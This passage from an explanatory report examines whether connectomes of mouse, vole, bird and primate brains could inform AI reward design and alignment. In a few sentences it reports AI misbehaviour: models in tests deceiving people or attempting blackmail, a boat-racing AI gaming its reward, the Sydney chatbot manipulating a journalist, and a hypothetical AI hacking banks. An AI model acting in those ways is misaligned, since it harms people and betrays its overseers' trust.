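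Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who led the work on the Langlieb atlas, connect these findings to Byrnes's theory in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). Most of a mouse's neurons are in its cortex and cerebellum, but those regions repeat largely the same few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types, and most small areas within them have types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe the relation as a power law,

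T = c · Nᵃ

where *N* is the number of neurons in a region, *T* is the number of types and *c* is a constant. They propose that the exponent *a* is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With made-up exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. Evolution can therefore enlarge a cortex by making more copies of the same cells, but a new instinct may need new types.

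This fits Byrnes's theory well, but Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring their argument, so their paper interprets the atlases rather than providing separate evidence. The atlases also don't show that the extra cell types produce rewards. Chen and Macosko's example is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit moves dozens of muscles in order while keeping food out of the airway. Much of the diversity may serve functions like this, which are not useful to AI.

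The cell types may also be less distinct than the counts suggest. Yao and colleagues found that the lower part of the brain has more types that closely resemble each other, while the upper part has fewer, very different ones. Langlieb and colleagues say that learning which types are permanent will take more data, collected at different times of day and under different conditions.

Even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out much of how these circuits work. Langlieb and colleagues found that 81% of cell types make at least one neuropeptide and 92% have receptors for more than three. The steering subsystem also changes with puberty, body fat and dominance, which Chen and Macosko compare to updating the variables in a program. A map of a male made after he became dominant might therefore differ from one made before.

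### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Payne want the US government to pay for maps of whole mammal brains so that AI developers can study their reward circuits. Their proposed Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would receive $30 million a year for five years through the National Science Foundation. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would pay for staff, supplies and computing. They argue that companies won't make these maps because they couldn't profit much from public ones, and that university laboratories can't easily put dozens of engineers on one goal for five years. A temporary non-profit would do the work and then hand its equipment to other projects.

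In the first year, the team would install the microscopes and release images of ten cubic millimetres of brain. By the end of the second, it would deliver a male mouse's connectome, labelled with cell types and neurotransmitters. In the third, it would label reward circuits and build a viewer that AI laboratories could search. In the fourth, it would add three more species and invite alignment researchers, who try to make AI's goals match what people want, to look for useful circuits. In the final year, it would finish the data and open the facility to others. This schedule and budget depend on mapping becoming much cheaper.

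Marblestone and Payne describe this as five species, but their list has five brains from four species, chosen for their different social lives:

| Brain | Why they chose it |
|---|---|
| Mouse, male and female | The standard laboratory mammal |
| Prairie vole | Forms lasting pairs |
| Tree shrew | Closer to primates, and very territorial |
| Naked mole-rat | Lives in highly cooperative colonies |

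None of these brains is large, but that matters little for studying why one animal bonds with its mate, which requires species that differ in bonding. Brains of different sizes would be needed to study why a bigger brain is cleverer. Circuits that all four species share are probably basic to mammals, and circuits that only one has may help to explain its unusual behaviour. Marblestone and Payne also want several species so that researchers don't mistake a peculiarity of mice for a general principle.

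The choice of species could be better for this purpose. In his essay, Marblestone suggests comparing related species with different social instincts, but these four are not close relatives, so their brains will differ in many ways unrelated to social life. Comparing prairie voles with meadow voles, close relatives that don't form lasting pairs, would be much cleaner. The plan also includes only one brain per species, except for mice, so it would be hard to tell whether a difference between voles and mice is typical of the species or particular to that one vole.

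Research on voles also suggests that wiring may not be the most important difference. Thomas Insel and Lawrence Shapiro reported in 1992 that prairie voles and the less faithful montane voles have oxytocin receptors in different parts of the brain. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to add receptors for a related hormone, vasopressin, to the forebrains of male meadow voles, which then came to prefer their partners to strangers without any need to change the wiring. But in a study published in 2023, prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs. Voles are among the best-studied examples of social bonding, yet researchers are still far from a full explanation. A map that also labelled receptors would help much more than one that showed only connections.

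### Working out what the circuits do

Someone would still have to interpret the maps. Langlieb and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the cell types in their atlas have hardly been studied. An explanation of one patch of cortex might apply to the rest, but Chen and Macosko warn that this probably won't work in the steering subsystem, where each circuit may need its own explanation.

Researchers could start from cells whose function they know and trace their connections outwards. Byrnes suggests finding a brainstem detector for faces or other signs of the animal's own species, listing every group of cells it connects to, and testing them one at a time. The aim is to find the signal that another animal is present, which he thinks triggers many social instincts. A connectome would supply the list almost immediately, but the tests would still take years. Shiu and colleagues had to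 breed flies for each of the 106 cell types in their feeding test, and mice breed much more slowly.

Researchers have also learned a good deal about drives without a connectome. By stimulating particular cells in rodents, they have produced thirst, itching, nausea and signs of loneliness. In 2014, Dulac's laboratory found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that control how adults treat pups. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when the researchers switched these neurons on, the males groomed them instead.

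Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has said he is more hopeful about AI alignment because the maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a far more capable mother. Marblestone thinks this idea could become a research programme. The mouse experiment shows that a small group of cells can have a large effect on whether an animal cares for the helpless, but it doesn't show how to build that kind of care into an AI.

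### Whether AI needs a reward function like an animal's

Language models learned much of their social behaviour without such circuits, first by imitating human-written text and then through further training on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne argue that this shapes what a model does but seems to leave its hidden goals untouched. They compare the risk to a sociopath who cooperates without caring about anyone, and point to tests in which models deceived people or tried blackmail.

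Marblestone admits that Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence as they are. AI's progress since 2024 makes this outcome more likely. But developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding them when a program they write passes its tests, so developers still have to decide what to reward.

It isn't clear that an animal's reward function would be safer. People have one that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years, and they still exploit it with refined sugar and addictive drugs. Chen and Macosko compare this to an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus points. They suggest that AI is hard to align partly because it lacks the many opposing drives that keep each other in check in an animal. Researchers could test this now,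 without a map, by giving one AI a single reward and another a set of competing ones.

Some human drives would also be bad to copy. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* warns against assuming that everything about people is safe. Its example is Sydney, a 2023 chatbot trained on human text that declared its love for a journalist and urged him to leave his wife. The circuit that Byrnes proposes as the source of compassion for people we like would produce spite towards people we hate, so anyone who copied it would need a way to keep the compassion without the spite.

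Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's, so a mouse or a vole may be a poor guide to human kindness. Marblestone points out that very few genes separate people from chimpanzees. Both could be right, because changing a few connections in a reward circuit could greatly change what an animal wants. At most, the general method is likely to carry over from a mouse, with crude innate signals training more sophisticated ones.

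Anyone who wants to give an AI many specialised teaching signals may already be able to study a complete example in the fruit fly. Marblestone notes that about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron train the fly's mushroom body. Langlieb and colleagues found only 13 types of dopamine neuron in the whole mouse brain, but the counts aren't really comparable because they sorted cells by genes, while the fly's types are based partly on where each neuron goes. A map of mammalian reward circuits would mostly add information about what to reward, since fruit flies don't raise their young or bond with a mate.

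### Goals or abilities

Byrnes thinks most of this content affects what an AI would want rather than what it could do. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, who lack some of the usual social instincts but can still master language, science and long-term planning. He expects developers to leave social instincts out by default, because AI can become powerful without them and nobody yet knows how to write them as code. Developers would more likely invent simple rewards, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance. That reward could work well until the AI was clever enough to raise the balance by hacking banks.

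He thinks a few innate drives may be necessary for general intelligence. One is curiosity, at least early in training, before a system has learned that new information is useful. Another is a tendency to attend to people and speech, without which a curious system might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. He doesn't think either would be hard to build. AI researchers have already used artificial curiosity to win a difficult video game, and software can easily recognise speech.

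Marblestone sees more potential for improving AI's abilities. He suspects that the brain trains different areas on different signals at different ages, and that this helps people learn from so little data. His essay describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that does something similar. It starts with a simple cue for when one object moves another, and a face detector that directs it to people's eyes. Things that move other things are usually hands, so the model learns to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so it then learns to tell where a person is looking. Following someone's gaze helps a child learn by imitation.

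If brains contain many tricks like this, a map of the steering subsystem could help with RussellThor's worry about how much data machines need. It would probably help most in robotics, where data is scarcer than text. But Ullman and his colleagues got their idea from studies of infants, without a connectome. A larger learning subsystem also seems to matter more for intelligence than a richer set of drives. Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly learning subsystem, makes up 87% of the brain in people, 79% in chimpanzees and 22% in frogs.

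A map of reward circuits would be relevant mainly to AI's goals. It would probably do little for people who, like RussellThor, hope for a sudden gain in ability, but it would be more useful to people who worry about what goals powerful AI will have. The plan to map five whole brains would serve both groups, because it would include the cortex. People who care only about goals could ask for a map of just the hypothalamus and brainstem. That would be a much smaller job, but the map would cut off the long fibres that carry reward signals to the rest of the brain.

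## Birds as an alternative to mammals

The case for mapping a mammal's brain assumes that it has something worth copying that simpler brains lack. RussellThor thought the same of birds, since he believed that mammals and birds both learn better than lizards. But birds challenge the idea that this advantage comes from the cortex. Crows and parrots solve problems at a level that researchers often compare with that of apes, yet no bird has a six-layered cortex. Most of a bird's pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, consists of dense clusters of neurons instead.

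The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago, according to *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*. If the two groups evolved their complex forebrain circuits separately after that, the features they share are better evidence of what learning requires than the features of either group alone. A feature found only in mammals might be essential to intelligence or an accident of their ancestry, and studying mammals alone can't show which.

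### What crows and parrots can do

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes the broadest comparison. At four, eight, 12 and 16 months old, eight hand-raised ravens took tests designed for primates, on subjects such as quantities, cause and effect, and communication. The researchers compared their scores with those of 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The ravens did about as well as the apes on everything except spatial skills, and they were nearly at their best by four months. However, eight hand-raised birds may not be typical of ravens.

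Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University tested planning in ravens in 2017. Five birds learned that dropping a stone into a box released food. The researchers took the box away, and later let each bird choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the choice. The ravens picked the stone about 80% of the time, and did at least as well when they had to wait 17 hours.

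The ravens may not have been planning. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a simple learner for which an object becomes rewarding in itself after it has led to food, and the simulation matched the ravens' results without any planning. If the ravens learned this way, they used a kind of learning that AI researchers have had for decades.

The best parrot experiment is harder to explain in this way. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor taught six kea, a New Zealand parrot, that black tokens earned food and orange ones didn't. An experimenter then drew one token from each of two transparent jars, hid them in closed fists, and let the bird choose a fist. The kea favoured the fist that had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars held the same number of black ones. Chimpanzees pass similar tests.

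### More neurons in less space

Parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek et al., 2016), a study of 28 species. They have two to four times as many neurons as rodents with brains of the same mass, according to Medical Xpress' *Research gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016). A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain.

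The location of neurons also seems to matter. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, compared crows and rooks with the ostrich, which has the largest brain of any bird but isn't known for cleverness. The ostrich's forebrain weighs about three times as much as a crow's, but the total number of neurons in the pallium was broadly similar. The crows and rooks had twice as many neurons in the associative areas, which combine information and mostly receive no direct input from the senses.

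AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to separate the effect of neuron count on intelligence from the effect of how neurons are arranged. It paired a macaw with a squirrel monkey, which each have just over three billion neurons, and a grey parrot with an owl monkey, which each have about half as many. Eighty-three people read descriptions of how the animals behave in the wild, with the species disguised where possible. They rated the two animals with more neurons as more intelligent, mainly because those animals use tools, and rated neither birds nor primates above the other. This is weak evidence, since the raters weren't experts and nobody had checked the method against laboratory tests. Nobody has proved that neuron counts cause the differences in intelligence either, as Erich Jarvis, who studies the brains of songbirds and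 parrots, told Scientific American in *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*.

Neuron counts do bear on RussellThor's comparison with lizards. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiles counts for 251 species of reptile, bird and mammal. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as expected for a reptile of the same body weight, and the two groups evolved these higher numbers independently. So birds and mammals may outlearn lizards simply because they have more neurons. AI developers can already make networks bigger without a brain map.

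The Asian water monitor, a large lizard, could help test whether neuron numbers explain how much practice animals need to learn a task. It has 78 million neurons, slightly more than a mouse. If mice need far less practice than monitors to learn the same task, neuron numbers alone can't explain the difference, though the two animals also distribute their neurons differently across the brain.

### The cost of mapping a finch

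The zebra finch is the songbird that neuroscientists study most. Its brain is smaller than a mouse's and has nearly twice as many neurons:

zebra finch: 130 million neurons ÷ 350 mm³ ≈ 370,000 per mm³

mouse: 70 million neurons ÷ 440 mm³ ≈ 160,000 per mm³

A direct count in finch brain agrees fairly well. In *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, Rother, Januszewski and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 8,576 neurons in a block of about 0.025 mm³, or about 340,000 per cubic millimetre.

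The cost of imaging depends mostly on volume, so imaging a whole finch brain would cost about 20% less than imaging a mouse's, and less than half as much per neuron. Tracing and proofreading may not be cheaper, because the finch brain has more cells to check. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a senior author on the 2016 study, attributes birds' high neuron density to most of their neurons staying small and locally connected. If so, a small block of bird brain should cut off fewer of its neurons' connections than a block of the same size from a mouse.

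Cleverer birds don't offer the same saving. A raven has about 2 billion neurons in 14,000 mm³, roughly a mouse's density in 32 times the volume. A finch's brain is cheap to map, but nobody has shown that finches solve problems as ravens do.

### Whether the two forebrains evolved separately

In the 1960s Harvey Karten noticed that sensory signals pass through similar circuits in the bird's pallium and the mammal's cortex. According to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, he proposed that both groups had inherited the same circuit and that mammals had merely arranged it in layers.

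In 2020, Martin Stacho, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues found a closer resemblance to the mammalian cortex when they used polarised light to trace the direction of nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls. According to the review *Conscious birds*, the sensory areas have layers and columns, with fibres crossing at right angles and the same small circuit repeated, much as in mammals.

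Researchers found no cortex-like columns outside the sensory areas of the bird forebrain. The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) is a bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and self-control. It is rich in dopamine and connects to most of the forebrain, but *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that it lacks the cortex's columns. The NCL is part of the associative tissue in which crows have many extra neurons. Crows do their most demanding thinking in regions without columns, which counts against the idea that intelligence depends on cortical columns.

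Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 examined the origin of the circuits that birds and mammals share. Fernando García-Moreno's group in Spain tracked when and where the neurons of the sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. Corresponding neurons form at different times and in different parts of the embryo's brain, so the group concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Henrik Kaessmann's group in Heidelberg compared cell types and found that birds share most inhibitory types with mammals and reptiles, but that the excitatory types have diverged outside the hippocampus. Stein Aerts's group in Belgium compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type and found that some excitatory neurons matched more closely between birds and mammals than others.

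These results conflict with Karten's explanation, but not with what Stacho and his colleagues saw, because similar wiring can evolve twice. There is also some tension among the 2025 studies. Both the German and the Belgian groups found that neurons in the mesopallium, an associative area of the bird's pallium, resemble those in the deep layers of the cortex, which would be surprising if the two had entirely separate origins. Perhaps both lineages inherited a set of genetic programs and reused them in different places.

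| Feature | Mammals | Birds | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Most of the cortex | None | Mammals only |
| Repeated column-like circuit | Much of the cortex | Sensory areas | Probably separate |
| Executive area rich in dopamine | Prefrontal cortex | NCL | Probably separate |
| Many more neurons than reptiles | Yes | Yes | Separate |
| Basal ganglia that learn from dopamine | Yes | Yes | Inherited by both |

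The repeated sensory circuit is probably a good design if it evolved twice. AI already has something like it in convolutional networks, which apply the same small operation across an image. The last row is more interesting to anyone looking for a learning rule. The basal ganglia, a group of regions beneath the pallium, help animals learn which actions lead to reward, and in songbirds one part of them has a single, well-understood function.

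### How a zebra finch learns its song

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises until his own matches it. Chen and Goldberg compare this to learning from rewards. When a singing bird unexpectedly hits the right note, his dopamine neurons respond like those of a thirsty monkey given a sip of juice.

The credit assignment problem here is to work out which of the many things the bird did made the song better. Dopamine reaches a large number of synapses at once, so the signal can't by itself identify the one that deserves the credit. In a theory that Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg proposed, the answer depends on three inputs to a part of the basal ganglia called Area X. One comes from a region called HVC, whose neurons each fire at a particular moment in the song and so act as a clock. The second comes from LMAN, a region that makes the song vary from one attempt to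 the next, and it tells Area X what variation the bird has just tried. Dopamine is the third. As a formula,

Δw = η · h · b · D

where *w* is the strength of a synapse from one HVC neuron, *h* is 1 if that neuron has just fired, *b* is 1 if an LMAN neuron fired along with it, and *D* is the dopamine signal, positive if the song went better than expected and negative if it went worse. As in the fly's mushroom body, *η* sets the speed.

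Suppose a song has three notes, and a burst from one LMAN neuron raises the pitch. Note 2 is too low and the others are right. With *η* at 0.5, three attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | LMAN bursts during | Result | D | Synapse for note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Note 2 | Better | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Note 3 | Worse | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Note 1 | Worse | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

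Dopamine reaches all three synapses every time, but only the synapse that also received both other inputs changes. Area X sends its output back to LMAN through the thalamus, so in later songs the LMAN neuron fires more often during note 2 and the bird sings that note higher. In this general method, called node perturbation, a circuit varies a neuron's activity at random and keeps the variations that help, so no error signal has to travel backwards through the network.

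Experiments on living birds support much of this. In *A Basal Ganglia Circuit Sufficient to Guide Birdsong Learning*, Xiao, Chattree and colleagues (2018) used light to switch the dopamine input to this circuit on or off depending on the pitch at which the bird sang a syllable, and could shift its pitch up or down. In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) traced the rapid changes in a young bird's song to a specific set of synapses between the cortex-like areas and the basal ganglia.

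In a thesis from Fee's laboratory, *Driving Temporally Precise Learning in Individual Premotor Neurons using Closed-Loop Neurofeedback*, Scherrer (2025) tested the precision of song learning. He picked one LMAN neuron in each bird and played a burst of noise depending on how that neuron fired within a chosen 10-millisecond window of the song. Every bird learned to change that neuron's firing in that window, while neighbouring neurons that didn't affect the noise stayed the same. The brain identified the right neuron and moment from feedback that indicated only "good" or "bad".

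### A map that tested the theory

The theory predicts where different synapses should be on a neuron, which electron microscopy can check. The cells that learn in Area X, called medium spiny neurons, have dendrites covered in tiny knobs, or spines. A spine is partly sealed off from the rest of the cell, so it could hold a chemical tag that marks one synapse as eligible for change. Synapses from HVC need such tags, so they should be on spines. Synapses from LMAN have to signal an action to many spines at once, and would do this better from the shaft of the dendrite.

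Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, imaged blocks of Area X from two adult males. Software traced the cells and recognised HVC and LMAN axons by their shapes. In the larger dataset, the contact area divided like this:

| Source of the axon | On spines | On shafts |
|---|---|---|
| HVC (timing) | 79% | 18% |
| LMAN (variation) | 47% | 50% |

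The second bird gave nearly the same result, with 87% of the HVC area and 45% of the LMAN area on spines. The two kinds of axon clearly differ in the direction that the theory requires, but LMAN axons were predicted to prefer shafts, and they split about evenly. The result fits the prediction less well when synapses are counted instead of area, because about 60% of the LMAN synapses are on spines and the ones on shafts are larger. Kornfeld and colleagues suggest that the LMAN synapses on spines may carry information to the cell about earlier actions, which is possible but wasn't part of the original prediction.

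They also simulated one spiny neuron in detail. It learned when the LMAN input arrived on the shaft and failed when the same input arrived on a single spine. It learned again when the input arrived on four or more spines, so the shaft is a more efficient place for the signal but not the only one that works. The map can't show the chemical tag or any synapse changing.

This is still one of the best examples of using a map to test candidate learning rules, which is what Marblestone wants maps for. The test took a small block of tissue and a theory that made a definite claim about wiring. A map of the complete finch brain wouldn't have improved it much. People spent fewer than 1,000 hours correcting the smaller dataset, and the conclusions were the same without those corrections.

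AI researchers have known about this rule, node perturbation, since around 1990, so it probably won't surprise them. A closely related rule, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, underlies much of the reinforcement learning that developers now use on language models. Like other forms of trial and error, node perturbation becomes slow in large networks. Birds, mammals and lizards all inherited basal ganglia, so the circuit can't explain why birds and mammals might learn better than lizards.

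The companion map by Rother and colleagues may be more useful as a comparison. Textbooks describe two populations of spiny neurons in mammals with separate pathways, one that promotes actions and one that suppresses them. In the finch, 73% of the most completely traced spiny neurons connected to both pathways. Finches still learn their songs very precisely, so a clean separation is probably not essential to trial-and-error learning.

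### What researchers would give up

Mice are much easier to work with than finches. Researchers can choose from thousands of mouse strains, many of which let them label or control a single cell type. Finch researchers mostly have to deliver genes with viruses, and adapting a standard tool can be an achievement in itself. A reviewer of *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird* listed the team's optimisation of a light-controlled protein for zebra finches among the study's strengths.

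Birds also have no dataset like the cube of mouse cortex, which combines wiring with recorded activity. In 2023, *Connectomes* listed only one bird connectome, a pigeon map that showed bundles of fibres between regions but not individual synapses. Crows are a worse prospect because they mature slowly and are hard to breed in a laboratory. Ströckens and colleagues got theirs from hunters who were culling them as pests.

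These drawbacks matter most for a whole-brain project, which would need years of recordings and genetic work to interpret the wiring. Comparing small blocks would avoid many of them. Researchers could map a piece of a crow's NCL and a piece of a monkey's prefrontal cortex, each a fraction of a cubic millimetre, and look for wiring that both share but the sensory areas of the same animals lack. Nobody has published such a pair of maps.

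## Primates and the argument from scaling

RussellThor's case for mapping a mouse brain starts with chimpanzees. He thinks that someone who fully understood a chimpanzee's brain could easily scale it up to human level, because he sees no major differences between chimpanzee and human brains. This assumes that human ability comes from having more of the circuitry that chimpanzees have. Choosing the mouse also assumes that mice have that circuitry. The evidence is considerably better for chimpanzees than for mice.

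### Neuron counts in rodents and primates

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared neuron counts across species. Brain mass *M* grows with the number of neurons *N* at different rates in the two groups:

rodents: M ∝ N¹·⁵⁵

primates: M ∝ N¹·⁰⁶

With ten times as many neurons, a rodent's brain is about 35 times as heavy and a primate's about 11 times. The difference arises because rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, while primate neurons stay roughly the same size. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.45 grams, so a rodent with a human number of neurons would need a very large head:

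86 billion ÷ 70 million ≈ 1,230 times as many neurons

1,230¹·⁵⁵ ≈ 62,000 times the mass

62,000 × 0.45 g ≈ 28 kg

Herculano-Houzel's own figure is 35 kg, because she used a curve fitted to several rodent species rather than the mouse alone. The largest known brains, those of whales, weigh about 9 kg. She also did the reverse calculation, for hypothetical brains of human weight.

| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg | Primate brain of 1.5 kg | Actual human brain |
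|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |

The total number of neurons in the human brain is within 8% of what the primate rule predicts. The cortex fits less well, with about a third fewer neurons than predicted, but if people had an unusual kind of primate brain, one would expect it to have more. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* also reports that the ratio of cortical neurons to those in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate.

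Simulated neurons don't have to grow larger as more are added, so the weight of a giant rodent brain wouldn't matter to anyone running a mouse-like network on a computer. But the scaling rules do show that adding neurons changes how a brain is wired. *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), which includes a later review by Herculano-Houzel, reports that a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many that send fibres to distant areas. Someone building a larger network by stacking cortical columns would have to decide how much long-distance wiring to leave out.

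### From a chimpanzee to a human

*Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* gives 3.7 billion neurons for half of a chimpanzee's cortex, or about 7.4 billion for both halves. So a human has

16 billion ÷ 7.4 billion ≈ 2.2

times as many cortical neurons. The chimpanzee count comes from a single animal, and the human one depends on who did the counting. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, which would make the ratio anything from 1.4 to 2.8.

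Even the highest of these is small by AI standards, since GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If size were the only difference between chimpanzee and human brains, anyone with a working artificial chimpanzee brain could soon build a human one.

Herculano-Houzel also has an explanation for why apes didn't evolve larger brains. A billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day. Modern humans have about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, so they need another 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape eating raw food would struggle to find. She suggests that cooking removed this limit. If she is right, food limited the size of the chimpanzee's brain and its design may have been fine, though nobody has shown that cooking came early enough to be the cause.

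The prefrontal cortex is the part of the brain most often said to be special in humans. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in people and other primates alike. Other measurements give humans a larger share than other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's old figures of nearly 30% of the cortex in people, 17% in chimpanzees and 9% in marmosets. *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation* puts it at 22% of the mapped grey matter in people and 15% in macaques. The results differ partly because the first is a share of neurons and the others are shares of tissue, and partly because researchers draw the region's border in different places.

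Large-brained animals are a problem for any theory that explains human abilities by neuron count. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which leaves only about six billion elsewhere, so the elephant fits the theory if only cortical neurons count. Pilot whales are harder to explain. A Danish-led team reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with about 21 billion in people by similar methods. Either the whale count is wrong, or a large number of cortical neurons isn't enough for human abilities.

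Some differences between people and chimpanzees don't show up in neuron counts. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad, Trygve Bakken and colleagues at the Allen Institute compared one area of cortex in people, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. The species shared nearly all their cell types. But gene activity in chimpanzee neurons was more like that in gorilla neurons than in human ones, although chimpanzees are more closely related to people. Many of the genes whose activity had changed in the human lineage help form synapses or send signals across them.

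One genetic change found in humans but not chimpanzees improves learning in mice. Humans carry an extra, partial copy of the gene SRGAP2. In 2021, Franck Polleux's laboratory at Columbia reported that in mice given this copy, cortical neurons received more connections from other cortical neurons, and the mice got better at telling textures apart by touch. A perfect chimpanzee connectome wouldn't contain this change, but researchers might find it by accident while trying different numbers of connections per neuron.

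So RussellThor's claim that there are "no major differences" is a fair summary of the cell types and neuron counts, but it is still unknown whether the claim also holds for how the two brains learn.

### Whether a mouse already has the circuit

By the earlier estimate of 1,000 columns against 1.6 million, a mouse's cortex would have to double in size ten or eleven times to match a human's, compared with about once for a chimpanzee's. This is a problem only if mice lack something important, and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether they lack a proper prefrontal cortex.

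Most of the human prefrontal cortex is "granular", meaning it has a clear layer 4 packed with small neurons. The corresponding part of a mouse's cortex has no such layer. Granular prefrontal areas seem to have first appeared in early primates, or in an ancestor that primates share with tree shrews, and monkeys and apes later gained more of them. Izquierdo accepts that rodents have no prefrontal cortex if it is defined by cell layers alone, but also considers other criteria, such as connections and gene activity.

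In *What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?*, Laubach, Amarante and colleagues (2018) surveyed researchers and found little agreement about which areas the term "rodent prefrontal cortex" covers. They think the rodent areas resemble the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner face of each hemisphere that helps monitor the outcomes of actions. *Primate homologs of mouse cortico-striatal circuits* describes growing agreement on this point, with three mouse areas matched to three human ones.

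The dispute is also about what the neurons do. When a monkey has to remember a location for a few seconds, some neurons in its dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, keep firing until it can respond. Laubach and colleagues report that several laboratories looked for such neurons in rats and none found many. The rat neurons that did keep firing tended to do so during an action, such as holding down a lever.

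Vertes, Palomero-Gallagher and Halassa take the opposite view. They divide the human prefrontal cortex into a medial stream, which mainly evaluates things, and a lateral stream, which mainly controls behaviour, and propose that the rodent's medial prefrontal cortex contains elements of both. *Comparative transcriptomic rhythms in the mouse and human prefrontal cortex* takes a position between the two. Mice show activity during the delay in memory tasks, but their prefrontal cortex probably doesn't match any single human region.

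How much this matters depends on what researchers want from the map. A learning rule could easily be the same in areas with and without a layer 4. But researchers looking for the architecture behind human planning can't count on finding it in a mouse.

Cortical areas also connect differently in mice and monkeys. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97% of the possible one-way links between areas exist in the mouse, compared with 62% in each of the two monkeys. This measure, called density, counts weak and strong links equally. A mouse's primary visual cortex exchanges signals with every other cortical area, while a monkey's exchanges them almost entirely with other visual areas.

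Magrou and colleagues argue that keeping brain areas apart lets a primate break information into pieces and recombine them, which would help with abstract thought. They infer this from anatomy and have not tested it directly. The separation could also be a side effect of brain size, because connections become exponentially rarer with distance in mice, rats, marmosets and macaques.

But even a side effect might be useful. Distance doesn't limit wiring in software, so an enlarged computer model of a mouse's cortex would keep its nearly complete wiring unless someone removed some of it. A monkey map might give them a reason to do so that a mouse map would not.

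Human neurons may differ too. In 2020 Matthew Larkum's group in Berlin found an unusual electrical response in the dendrites of layer 2 and 3 neurons, in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. The response is strongest for moderate input and weakens as the input grows. In the group's model, this lets one dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, a task that takes several simple artificial neurons. In 2021 Mark Harnett's group at MIT compared large layer 5 neurons in ten mammals. Nine, including the marmoset and the macaque, followed the same rule relating a neuron's size to its ion channels, but human neurons had fewer channels than it predicts. Nobody knows whether chimpanzee neurons also have fewer.

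An artificial network can make up for weaker neurons by using more of them, so these findings are a bigger problem for copying a human brain than for finding a learning rule.

### Language and cultural learning

Perhaps most human ability is learned from other people. In his interview with Marblestone, Patel mentions the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on societies that eat poisonous plants. Making one kind of bean safe takes about ten steps, and skipping any of them can make the eater ill. No individual could easily work out the recipe, but it can build up over generations if children copy their elders faithfully.

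Experiments with young children support part of this. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and to the 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans that researchers later compared with ravens. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but about twice as well on problems that involved learning from others or understanding what they meant. A two-year-old's brain is already far larger than a chimpanzee's, so if size alone brought general problem-solving ability, the children should have done better on the physical problems too. They may have been too young for the advantage to show.

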